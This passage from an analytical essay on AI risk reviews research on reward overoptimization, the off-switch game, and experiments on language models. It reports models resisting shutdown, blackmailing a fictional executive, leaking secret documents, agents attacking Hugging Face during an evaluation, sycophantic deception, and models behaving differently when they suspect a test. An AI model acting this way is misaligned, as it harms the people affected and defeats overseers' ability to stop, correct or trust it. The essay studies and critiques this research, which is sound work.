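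Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the model to argue for two lines of research. One is impact avoidance. If the robot holds fixed every attribute omitted from the proxy, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. But nobody can list those attributes, which is why they were omitted. The other is interactive reward learning, in which a person keeps revising the proxy. On the video site, the owner would reward watch time until it reached 2 and then stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such revision can guarantee steady improvement, but only if the robot wastes no resources, changes the world slowly relative to how fast the person reacts, and leaves her able to revise the proxy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites the model in support of a third priority, limiting how hard a system optimises.

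### Gao's curves

In 2022, Gao and two colleagues at OpenAI measured whether anything like the table happens in practice, using language models. Developers often train such models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score well. The reward model is a proxy for human judgment. To see when its scores stop matching that judgment, researchers would have to keep paying people to judge answers throughout training.

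Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human judges by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in their place. They called its scores "gold" and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and tracked the gold score.

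They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In both cases they measured how far the resulting answers had moved from the original model's answers, using a quantity called KL divergence, which is zero when nothing has changed. Writing d for its square root, they found that these curves fit the gold score R:

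Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β the later damage. Both curves rise and then fall, peaking at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e<sup>α/β − 1</sup> for reinforcement learning. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, which means picking the best of about 1,400 answers. The gold score would return to its starting value at d = 5, but reaching that point would take about 200 billion answers. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this practical limit, because it can keep moving the model step by step.

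Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality peaked later and higher. More comparison data also helped, though below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation but peaked at almost the same distance. The best evidence for the formulas is that one of them predicted results in advance, which few models in the study of AI risk have done. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000.

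In one of their examples, the question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten answers to choose from, the proxy picked "A sponge". With a hundred, it picked an answer about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score than the sponge but a much lower gold score. With 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored higher than the sponge. Single questions are noisy, as Gao and colleagues point out, but the pothole answer's high gold score also shows that the gold model can be wrong. Their experiment measures the gap between a small reward model and a large one but, as they acknowledge, it doesn't measure the gap between the large one and what people want.

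*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. The formula fitted well, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the result doesn't favor the logarithmic form. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues never found an explicit law for how overoptimization depends on the amount of preference data, which is the quantity a developer can most easily buy more of.

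The numbers are dated because they come from models of the GPT-3 family, which Gao and colleagues thought too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose. They warned that the curves might break down once systems could do so. After the Hugging Face attack, we can't assume that today's systems are too weak to do this. The curves are still good evidence that over-optimisation happens in trained networks, but we can't use them to estimate how often a current model hacks its reward.

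This work supports some practical priorities. Gao and colleagues called for reward models that hold up better under optimisation, and they used their formula to estimate the benefit of collecting fresh human feedback during training. If developers split the same total distance d into k rounds and retrain the reward model before each, the formula implies a gain of βd log k. This estimate assumes that α and β stay the same across rounds, which they had not tested.

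### Rare, enormous errors

Noise is the simplest explanation of a bad proxy, but noise alone can't produce Gao's curves. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus an independent random error, both normally distributed with the same spread. Selecting for a high score then selects equally for quality and for error, so quality rises half as fast as the score but never falls.

The result changes if the error is occasionally enormous, a case that Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Developers commonly add a penalty on KL divergence during training, hoping that a model which stays close to the original can't exploit the reward model much. Whether this works depends on how quickly large errors become rare, which is described by the tail of the error distribution. A tail is heavy if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

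Suppose the original policy's errors have a heavy tail, with probability 1/t³ of exceeding t. A new policy behaves the same way except that, one time in a hundred, it gives an answer whose error exceeds 1,000. Its average proxy score rises by about 10, and its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.15. If it instead gives an answer with an error above a million one time in 100,000, the score rises just as much and the divergence drops to about 0.0003. This policy is almost identical to the original by KL divergence and scores far better, but it is no more useful. With an exponential tail, where the probability is e<sup>−t</sup>, the same gain requires a divergence of about 10 in either case, so a penalty on KL divergence is effective at discouraging such changes.

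Kwa and colleagues call the bad outcome in their theorem "catastrophic Goodhart". "Catastrophic" here means that optimisation leaves true utility no better than it was before training, not that anybody was harmed.

They then checked whether real reward models have heavy tails by using two open ones, the larger with 7 billion parameters, to score 30,000 sequences of random text and 16,000 answers from a chat model. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, but the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. Since sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched directly for text with very high scores. The highest-scoring text they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a divergence of more than 13 and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

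This result is reassuring about heavy tails, but it doesn't explain why Gao's gold scores fell. If errors have thin tails and are independent of quality, optimising should keep improving quality. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption probably fails. The answers that a reward model overrates most may be bad *because* of the features it overrates. For example, a reward model that learned that longer answers are usually better might overrate an answer that is bad because it is far too long. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones, or that a stronger search might have found what theirs missed. The check covers only two models, from around 2023, and it measures the tail of the score, so the tail of the error has to be inferred.

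The lesson for developers is to measure the reward's tails and not rely on the KL penalty alone. Gao and colleagues had already found that in their set-up the penalty acted like stopping training early and gave no extra quality at a given KL distance from the original model, though they suspected that other training settings might change this. Capping the reward removes heavy tails, but a capped reward can be a bad proxy. For example, a stock-trading system with capped rewards is penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

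### The off-switch game

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's interactive remedy works only if the machine lets a person intervene. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models when it would. A robot considering an action has three options. It can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it proceed or switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is.

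Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 8 = −2, and switching off gives 0. If the person always judges correctly, she allows the action when it is worth +10 and stops it when it is worth −20, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore does best by leaving the off switch alone, even without being programmed to obey. Waiting is better because the person's decision gives the robot information it lacks, and using free information never makes a decision worse on average.

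Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

People make mistakes, though. If the person errs with probability q, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 6(1 − q) − 8q = 6 − 14q. This beats switching off only when q is below 3/7, so the robot defers as long as the person is wrong less than about 43% of the time.

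That tolerance shrinks quickly as the robot becomes more confident. If the probability of +10 rises to 0.99, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1q, so the robot defers only if the person errs less than about 2% of the time. When the person is too unreliable to defer to, the robot now acts without asking, instead of switching itself off as in the original example.

A robot that is confident it knows what a person wants should sometimes ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. But a robot whose confidence is misplaced has the same reason to ignore the switch. A robot that keeps learning about the person will also lose its reason to defer as its uncertainty disappears, a problem that writers on alignment call fully updated deference. This does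 little harm if the robot has learned correctly, but if it has learned the wrong thing, the switch stops working just when people need it.

Designers can't solve this problem by making a robot very unsure of everything, because in the model a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants defers more but achieves less. The loss grows with the number of actions it must choose among. A developer competing for customers would therefore have a reason to reduce the uncertainty.

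Other papers examine whether the theorem holds under different assumptions. In its analysis of fallible people, the original paper assumed a normal distribution for the robot's beliefs and a particular formula for human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic and solves the game for arbitrary beliefs and patterns of error. The theorem is weakened more when the machine knows things that the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* finds that an AI helping perfectly rational people will then sometimes avoid shutdown, even in optimal play. A system more capable than its supervisor will normally have such private information, so the guarantee is weakest for the systems that people would most want it to cover.

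The original game also makes the person's decision the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide for itself.

### When the robot's uncertainty is wrong

The theorem assumes that the robot considers the true outcome possible. Suppose the designers of the robot in the first example overlooked the bad outcome, so the robot is certain the action is worth +10. It then values waiting for a person who errs with probability q at 10(1 − q), which is less than 10 for any q above zero. The robot therefore acts at once and treats any attempt to stop it as a mistake, even though the action's real expected value is −2.

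Carey's objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) rests on this kind of error. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), whose models many researchers now call assistance games, is the broader framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, a risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the person, and a safe one is always worth 1. In one system out of ten, a programmer's sign error turns the −50 into +54. The faulty robot is still uncertain whether the risky action is worth 2 or 54, but either value beats both the safe action and shutting down, so nothing the person does can change its choice.

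The faulty robot loses 50 in one case out of twenty, which lowers the average outcome by 2.5. The other cases raise it by at most 1.9, so the person expects to lose by using the robot, whatever instructions she gives. If the designers instead hard-code the robot to shut down on command, she can order the safe action, press the button if the robot disobeys, and expect to gain 0.9.

A robot with hard-coded shutdown may still foresee the button and avoid it. Carey considers giving the robot extra reward equal to whatever it would lose by shutting down. This works if avoiding the button would slightly reduce the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it would bring a small gain, for instance because the robot can use the button's parts for something else. He recommends a small shutdown module whose code engineers can verify, in a robot that has no incentive to remove the module even if its reward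 function or beliefs contain serious errors.

One reply, in the Alignment Forum post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, is that misspecification is a real problem but any method can fail if people implement it wrongly. ("Corrigible" describes a system that accepts correction.) This is true, and it explains why researchers did not abandon the framework, but I don't think it meets the objection. An off switch is meant for when everything else has gone wrong, so it matters a great deal how many other parts have to be right for it to work. The off-switch theorem needs correct beliefs about human values, whereas a verified module needs only a few lines of correct code.

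The two sides disagree less than one would expect from the titles. The reply grants that some methods are more fragile than others, and Carey thought it quite feasible to use the CIRL framework to describe a system with a verified module. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already listed misspecification as future work.

The game has motivated research on systems that learn what people want and stay suitably unsure of it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) continues this work and proves that such learning has a limit. When one action is best under two different goals, a robot that only watches a person take it can't become certain which goal she has, however rational she is. For example, someone who fills a kettle may want tea or coffee. Carey's objection has motivated research on shutdown mechanisms that don't depend on the rest of the system. *AI Research Considerations for Human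 Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites the objection when it presents corrigibility as a separate research direction.

### From poor results to catastrophe

None of these models includes a catastrophe. In Gao's experiment, the worst possible outcome was a bad answer to a riddle. In the off-switch game, the −20 could stand for anything from a ruined dinner to a war. To conclude that such machines could cause mass death, one has to add assumptions that are not in the mathematics.

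Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem shows most clearly what conditions must hold for an imperfect objective to lead to catastrophe. The proxy must omit an attribute whose lowest possible level would be catastrophic, which is true of human survival but not of the diversity of recommended videos. The system must be able to push the world towards that level, which takes far more than the ability to write text. Pursuing the proxy must compete with survival for resources, and the competition must continue long after the damage becomes visible. Finally, every attempt to revise the objective or stop the system must fail. The power-seeking theorems are one attempt to argue for this last condition, with the limits already described.

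Even a misaligned system with overwhelming power might have reasons for restraint. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) models a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants people's zinc to make paperclips. It buys the zinc if people can punish theft and steals it otherwise. Thompson then removes people's protections one at a time. If people can't punish the system but can flee to a rival, taking too much drives them away and reduces what it can take later. If they can't flee either, a patient system still gains more by taking a share every year than by taking everything once. At a discount factor of 0.9, for example, taking 30 units a year is worth 300 in total, compared with a single haul of 100.

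He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people have no credible sanctions and no way out, and the system is short-sighted. This is a useful correction to arguments that infer extinction directly from misalignment and power. But in his model the system holds back because it gains from what people produce. If machines could make the same things more efficiently with the same land and energy, the system would lose that reason to keep people alive. Even if people survived, living permanently under a machine that takes most of what they make would arguably end their prospects for good, which would count as an existential catastrophe although nobody had died.

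## Whether trained systems fit the models of agents

The power-seeking theorems and the off-switch game are about agents with definite goals. Developers do not write goals into today's language models, and the trained models may or may not behave like these agents. Researchers have tested whether language models have stable and coherent preferences, whether they protect themselves or use means their task does not allow, and whether their behaviour in a test predicts their behaviour in use. Most of the systems tested date from 2024 and 2025 and have newer successors, so the exact rates of these behaviours matter less than the conditions that raised or lowered them.

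### Coherent choices and scattered errors

An agent that maximises a reward function ranks outcomes consistently, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models do the same. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They repeated each question several times, presenting the two outcomes in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each one.

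They then looked for utilities that would explain the choices. In their statistical model, the utility of an outcome varies from one occasion to the next around a mean μ with variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the mean for x is higher by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the formula predicts that the language model will choose x about 84% of the time. Each outcome has the same μ and σ² in every comparison, so the formula can fit thousands of choices only if they are roughly consistent.

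The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of options formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce cycles in a quarter of triples. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible outcomes, as an expected-utility maximiser would.

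Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". Some of the values are troubling. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models were more strongly opposed to outcomes in which an AI gains power by force, and the models' moderate preference for other kinds of power did not grow with size. But larger models also gave lower ratings than smaller ones to futures in which their own strong preferences had been reversed. Bostrom's argument predicts such a bias towards keeping one's goals, although Mazeika and colleagues say the result doesn't show that models actively resist changes to their values.

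This kind of consistency is easier to achieve than it sounds. A model that ranked the 500 outcomes by how cheerful their descriptions were would have no cycles in its preferences, but we could infer little from its ranking about what it would do with access to a company's email. Averaging over the order of the options also hides any effect of that order on the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would appear indifferent between all outcomes.

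A harder test is whether the utilities predict a model's answers to open-ended questions. Mazeika and colleagues asked, for example, which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) studies the variation that Mazeika and colleagues averaged out. It divides a model's error into bias, the part that is the same on every attempt, and variance, the part that differs between attempts. Suppose the right answer is 10. A system that always answers 14 has a squared error of 16, all due to bias. A system that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same squared error, all due to variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". They compare failures with low error-incoherence to the pursuit of a wrong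 goal and failures with high error-incoherence to industrial accidents.

The researchers sampled at least 30 answers to most questions from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, using science questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires. Errors became more incoherent the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took. Because hard questions take longer, the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate but more incoherent. Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though that trend was noisy.

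Hägele and colleagues expect advanced systems on complex tasks to fail inconsistently more often than by steadily pursuing a wrong goal. Their measure, error-incoherence, supports this less than it seems to because it is the share of error due to variance. If a better model cuts the error due to bias from 8 to 1 and the error due to variance from 2 to 1, its error-incoherence rises from 20% to 50%, even though it has become less erratic. They also argue that systems which optimise a fixed goal have measure zero among all possible dynamical systems. This argument has the same weakness as Yao's argument about safe policies, since training does not pick systems at random.

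The experiments used tasks with well-defined right answers, and the researchers believe that none had a seriously flawed training objective. They worry that if the objective is flawed, consistent error will come to dominate as models improve. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model assumes a flawed objective, a proxy that omits something people value, so the experiments do not count against the model.

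The two sets of results are compatible, because a model's average choices can form a consistent ranking even when its separate attempts at a long task fail in different ways. The assumption of coherent preferences would gain support if a model's ranking stayed the same after rewording and a change of role, and also predicted what the model did with real tools. Reasons to doubt the assumption would include small changes of wording that reversed the ranking, or a capable model trained on a flawed objective whose errors still varied from one attempt to the next.

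### Models that avoided shutdown

The power-seeking theorems imply that staying switched on is useful for many goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade, a research group, tested whether language models resist being shut down. Thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, requesting each one with a command. Partway through, they received a warning that the next request would trigger a script that shut them down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

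Palisade then added an instruction to comply with shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. An instruction that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction" reduced Grok 4's resistance to 2%.

*Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, by Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) at Google DeepMind, reports an experiment in a similar environment to find out why models behave this way. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each version of the environment. In the original version, it complied in 7% of runs, but the other 93% were not all sabotage, because reading a file or trying to save results before the shutdown also counted as non-compliance. When they warned Gemini beforehand that it must allow a shutdown, compliance rose to 84%. It rose to 100% when they added that this took precedence over the maths and explained how to comply, and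 it stayed there when they told Gemini that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. The same clarified instructions eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini.

In another version, the shutdown came only after Gemini had submitted its answers, and Gemini again complied every time. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that ambiguous instructions explain the resistance better than a "survival drive" does, although they don't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation. They see the danger as accidents in which neither the user nor the model intends harm.

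These experiments are good evidence against a strong desire to survive for its own sake, but not against instrumental convergence, which concerns survival as a means. Gemini often tried to avoid shutdown when shutdown would keep it from finishing its task, and never did when the task was finished. An agent that cared only about the task would do the same. A commenter on the post makes much the same objection, and adds that models follow explicit instructions for now but that nobody can list every harmful means in a prompt. One of the researchers replied that a goal users set and can override with a sentence is much less worrying than one a model carries from task to task.

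They therefore disagree about how reliably a general instruction can stop a model from using means that would help it complete a task. The maths experiment can't settle this, because the successful instruction mentioned shutdown explicitly. A better test would be to tell a model only that its operators' wishes come first, give it a long task, and then interrupt it in a way the instruction didn't mention.

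Thorstad argues that Palisade's results lend little support to fears of existential catastrophe. The experiment involved a single task in which no serious harm was possible, and a substantial problem remained in only one of the thirteen models once the instructions were clear. He is right that resistance during a maths quiz is far from a catastrophe. But the small number of resisting models is less reassuring, because the three that resisted most at first were also the most capable.

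### Blackmail and break-ins

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested more harmful behaviour in *Agentic misalignment* (2025). Sixteen models from several developers played an email assistant at a fictional company. In the main scenario, the assistant had instructions to promote American interests, but the company was moving away from that goal. The assistant also learned from emails that an executive planned to replace it that day, and that he was having an affair. Anthropic measured how often each model tried to blackmail him. It also tested the threat of replacement without a conflict over goals. In a separate scenario, it kept the conflict but guaranteed that the model would not be replaced, and measured how often each model leaked secret documents to a rival firm.

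| Model | Blackmail: threat and goal conflict | Blackmail: threat only | Leak: goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

GPT-4.1 behaved like an agent that protects itself only to achieve its assigned goal. Claude Opus 4 did not, because it usually resorted to blackmail even when it had no assigned goal and the emails stated that its replacement would have the same priorities. This is the best evidence here for self-protection beyond a task. Anthropic could not determine how much of the behavior came from a desire for self-preservation, from bad reasoning that the model's survival served the company, or from suspicion of the set-up. *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, a post on the blog thezvi, relays the result of a test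 suggesting that the self-preservation depended on a single line of the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts.

The rates cannot be read as forecasts, because Anthropic's researchers repeatedly revised the prompts to make Claude misbehave more often and closed off milder options, for instance by implying that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind. But the threat and the goal conflict did cause the behaviour, since when the researchers removed both, no model blackmailed anybody and a model misbehaved in only one run of the leak scenario.

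Anthropic also tried telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage. The blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%. Clarified instructions worked far better in the shutdown experiments, but unlike Anthropic's instruction, they stated that they took priority over the assigned goal. Still, an explicit prohibition did not eliminate the blackmail, which supports the commenter's doubts about fixing such behaviour through prompts.

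The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI. OpenAI reported that the agents' goal was to steal solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's investigators later found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

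On either account, the agents went beyond the means their task allowed to do better at it, and neither account involves survival. The incident is stronger evidence than the blackmail experiment because nobody had written a story to tempt the agents into attacking a real company, but weaker because agents in a hacking evaluation are already working on ways to break into computers. An assistant that answers customers' emails may be much less likely to do anything similar.

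The evidence that trained systems gain forbidden means is therefore better than the evidence that they protect themselves. Self-protection would have strong support if models resisted a clearly worded shutdown when no task was at stake and nothing in their instructions encouraged them to continue. It would have less support if models accepted shutdown across many long tasks without special wording. The test for forbidden means is how often agents break an explicit limit when doing so would improve their score, compared with otherwise identical tasks in which it would not.

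### What the ape studies got wrong

In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers believed they had taught apes to use language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The excitement faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted the signs of his own chimpanzee, Nim. He found that trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that in one supposed sentence Nim had used 16 signs to demand an orange repeatedly.

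In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, is repeating these mistakes. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In their view, the research relies too heavily on anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and proper control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and attributes intentions to models without good grounds. One of their examples is the story that GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a test meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model.

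In shutdown experiments, models receive two conflicting instructions, to finish a task and to let themselves be shut down. Summerfield and colleagues regard the result as formally the same as that of a model which is told to recommend dessert A, learns that dessert B is better, and sometimes recommends one and sometimes the other. Nobody would cite the dessert result as evidence of existential risk.

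Rajamanoharan and Nanda's findings largely support this explanation of why models resist, and the cause of the conflict matters for choosing a remedy. But the comparison does not show that the resistance is harmless, because the failure rate matters whatever the cause. A restaurant can tolerate an assistant that recommends the wrong dessert one time in fifty, while an operator who needs to stop an agent in the middle of a dangerous mistake needs it to obey every time.

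Anthropic's blackmail study addresses part of the complaint about controls, since the misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers removed both motives, but it doesn't address the complaint that the scenario was contrived. Summerfield and colleagues compare a language model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster doesn't show how he behaves offstage. A defender of the experiments can reply that the actor's gun is a prop, whereas a model connected to a real email account sends real emails whichever role it is playing. The question then is how often ordinary work would lead a model into such a role, which the blackmail rates don't measure.

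The critics ask for better evidence because they think the risk of scheming deserves to be taken seriously, and they do not claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models. Anthropic made a related concession in 2026, when it presented further examples of misbehaviour. It urged caution about its frequency estimates because it had searched for interesting failures and had often tailored scenarios to particular models.

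### A theory with an easy test

Summerfield and colleagues also ask for clearer theories, but an experiment does little to support a theory if simpler explanations predict the same result. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) offers an elaborate theory of why AI systems flatter, fabricate and deceive. It models an agent that learns from experience but can only consider a limited set of beliefs about the world, all of which may be wrong.

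Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 if it deceives people successfully, 0 if it is caught, and 6 if it is honest. Deception then has the higher expected reward only if the chance of being caught is below 0.4. If the true chance is 0.7, deception yields 3 on average. But an agent that cannot believe the chance is above 0.3 expects at least 7 from deception, so it goes on deceiving however often people catch it. Xu and colleagues prove that in such cases the agent's range of possible beliefs determines its long-run behaviour. The proof is sound, but the conclusion depends on the assumption that no evidence can push the agent's belief outside that range.

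Xu and colleagues claim that experiments on six model families confirm the theory and "definitively" rule out standard equilibrium models, in which agents understand the world correctly. In one experiment, on sycophancy (the tendency to agree with users who are wrong), a model repeatedly chose between a sycophantic and an honest reply, each of which earned a reward with a fixed probability. They tested a ten-by-ten grid of probabilities, with ten runs of 50 choices for each combination. The model was shown its ten most recent results.

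The models mostly chose whichever reply was rewarded more than half the time. If both replies were rewarded that often, the models often got stuck on one, and if neither was, they kept switching. This matches the theory, but a system with no beliefs about the world would produce roughly the same pattern by following a much simpler rule: repeat a choice that was rewarded and otherwise switch.

The experiment shows that language models respond to rewards listed in their prompts. Xu and colleagues did not train the models, so the experiment doesn't show that deployed models are sycophantic because of false beliefs acquired in training. An obvious control would be to replace the honest and sycophantic replies with two desserts. If the pattern stayed the same, it would be evidence about how models learn from recent rewards, not about honesty in particular.

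### When a model recognises a test

All these experiments are much less informative if models behave differently outside tests. To examine this, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4, in the blackmail scenario, to consider first whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. Across 500 runs, it classified the scenario as an evaluation in 64.8% and as real in 21.4%, and gave no verdict in the rest. It blackmailed the executive in 6.5% of the runs it classified as evaluations and 55.1% of those it classified as real.

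Anthropic suggests that its tests may therefore underestimate misbehaviour in realistic settings. But asking the question also changed the model's behaviour. Even if every run without a verdict ended in blackmail, the overall rate would be only about 30%, compared with at least 86% when the model faced the same threat without the question. The gap between 6.5% and 55.1% is also only a correlation, because a model already heading towards blackmail may be more likely to write that the situation is real. Anthropic also warns that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect the process behind its actions.

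Suspicion of a test seems to have had the opposite effect in the shutdown experiment. Gemini often speculated that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle and that the real challenge was to get around it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found such speculation in 33% of non-compliant runs in the original version and in 89% of those with a warning. Out of every thousand runs, the number that were non-compliant without such speculation fell from about 620 to about 18. They did not report how often compliant runs contained the same speculation, so we can't tell how much of the resistance it caused.

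If systems blackmail less but resist shutdown more when they recognise a test, developers cannot apply a single correction to test results to predict how the systems will behave in use. They would have to learn the direction and size of the effect for each kind of behaviour.

Even measuring whether a model recognises that it is being tested is difficult. Summerfield and colleagues discuss a study in which models read transcripts and judged, with better than chance accuracy, whether each came from an evaluation. The study called this "evaluation awareness". But sorting other conversations is a different skill from recognising one's own situation, just as software can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones without being able to detect where its own computer is. Summerfield and colleagues also point to a widely cited note by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception,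 on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 3.7. Apollo described the analysis as less rigorous than its published papers.

The problem persists in later work. In its 2026 discussion of misbehaviour found by search, Anthropic warns that a model may act differently if it recognises that it is being evaluated, citing studies by Schoen and colleagues and by OpenAI and Apollo. It adds that how much a bad result matters depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use.

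The most direct check would compare a model's behaviour in a test with records of the same model doing the same kind of work for real users. Similar rates of rule-breaking would support using tests to predict behaviour in real use. A large difference would count against it, especially if the difference grew when models received clearer clues that they were in a test. Researchers could also vary those clues while keeping the task the same, to separate the effect of recognising a test from the effect of the task.

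In 2025, Anthropic said it knew of no real deployment in which a model had behaved as in the blackmail scenario. That was weak reassurance unless companies were looking for such cases and reporting what they found. METR has since documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies, The Decoder reports, and wants companies to log them systematically. It also wants the most serious incidents investigated, ideally by independent researchers, to find out what motivated the agents and how their training and deployment produced those motives.

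## Models of a race between developers

Testing a system thoroughly takes time, and a developer that does it may fall behind one that doesn't. Researchers model this pressure with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. For example, when everyone at a concert stands up to see better, nobody gets a better view, but anyone who sits down again sees nothing.

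### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers each choose to work fast or safely. A fast developer always beats a safe one, and two developers that make the same choice have equal chances of winning. A fast winner causes a catastrophe with probability p, and a safe winner never does. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth 0 to both, and a rival's win without a catastrophe is worth w, which is less than 1. If w = 0, a developer considers losing as bad as a catastrophe.

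| Choices | Developer's expected payoff | p = 0.3, w = 0 | p = 0.3, w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | (1 + w)/2 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Developer fast, rival safe | 1 − p | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Developer safe, rival fast | (1 − p)w | 0 | 0.42 |
| Both fast | (1 − p)(1 + w)/2 | 0.35 | 0.56 |

Both developers going fast is always an equilibrium. A developer that expects a fast rival gets (1 − p)w by staying safe and (1 − p)(1 + w)/2 by going fast, and (1 + w)/2 is larger than w. The factor 1 − p multiplies both amounts because a fast rival imposes the same risk whether or not the developer stays safe, so the danger doesn't affect which amount is larger.

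Both developers staying safe is also an equilibrium only if (1 + w)/2 is at least 1 − p, so p must be at least (1 − w)/2, which is 50% for w = 0 and 20% for w = 0.6. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In this game, even a developer with w = 0.6 would stop staying safe while its rival stayed safe if the risk were below 20%.

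With p = 0.3 and w = 0, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Going fast is better whatever the rival does, although both developers would prefer that both stay safe. With w = 0.6, a developer does best to match its rival, so it should stay safe only if it is at least 58% confident that the rival will too. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the usual label and lets readers enter their own probability of doom. Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma does depend on such estimates, and so does the remedy. In a prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to change the payoffs, whereas with w = 0.6 good evidence that the rival is working safely would be enough.

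### Capability, safety and enmity

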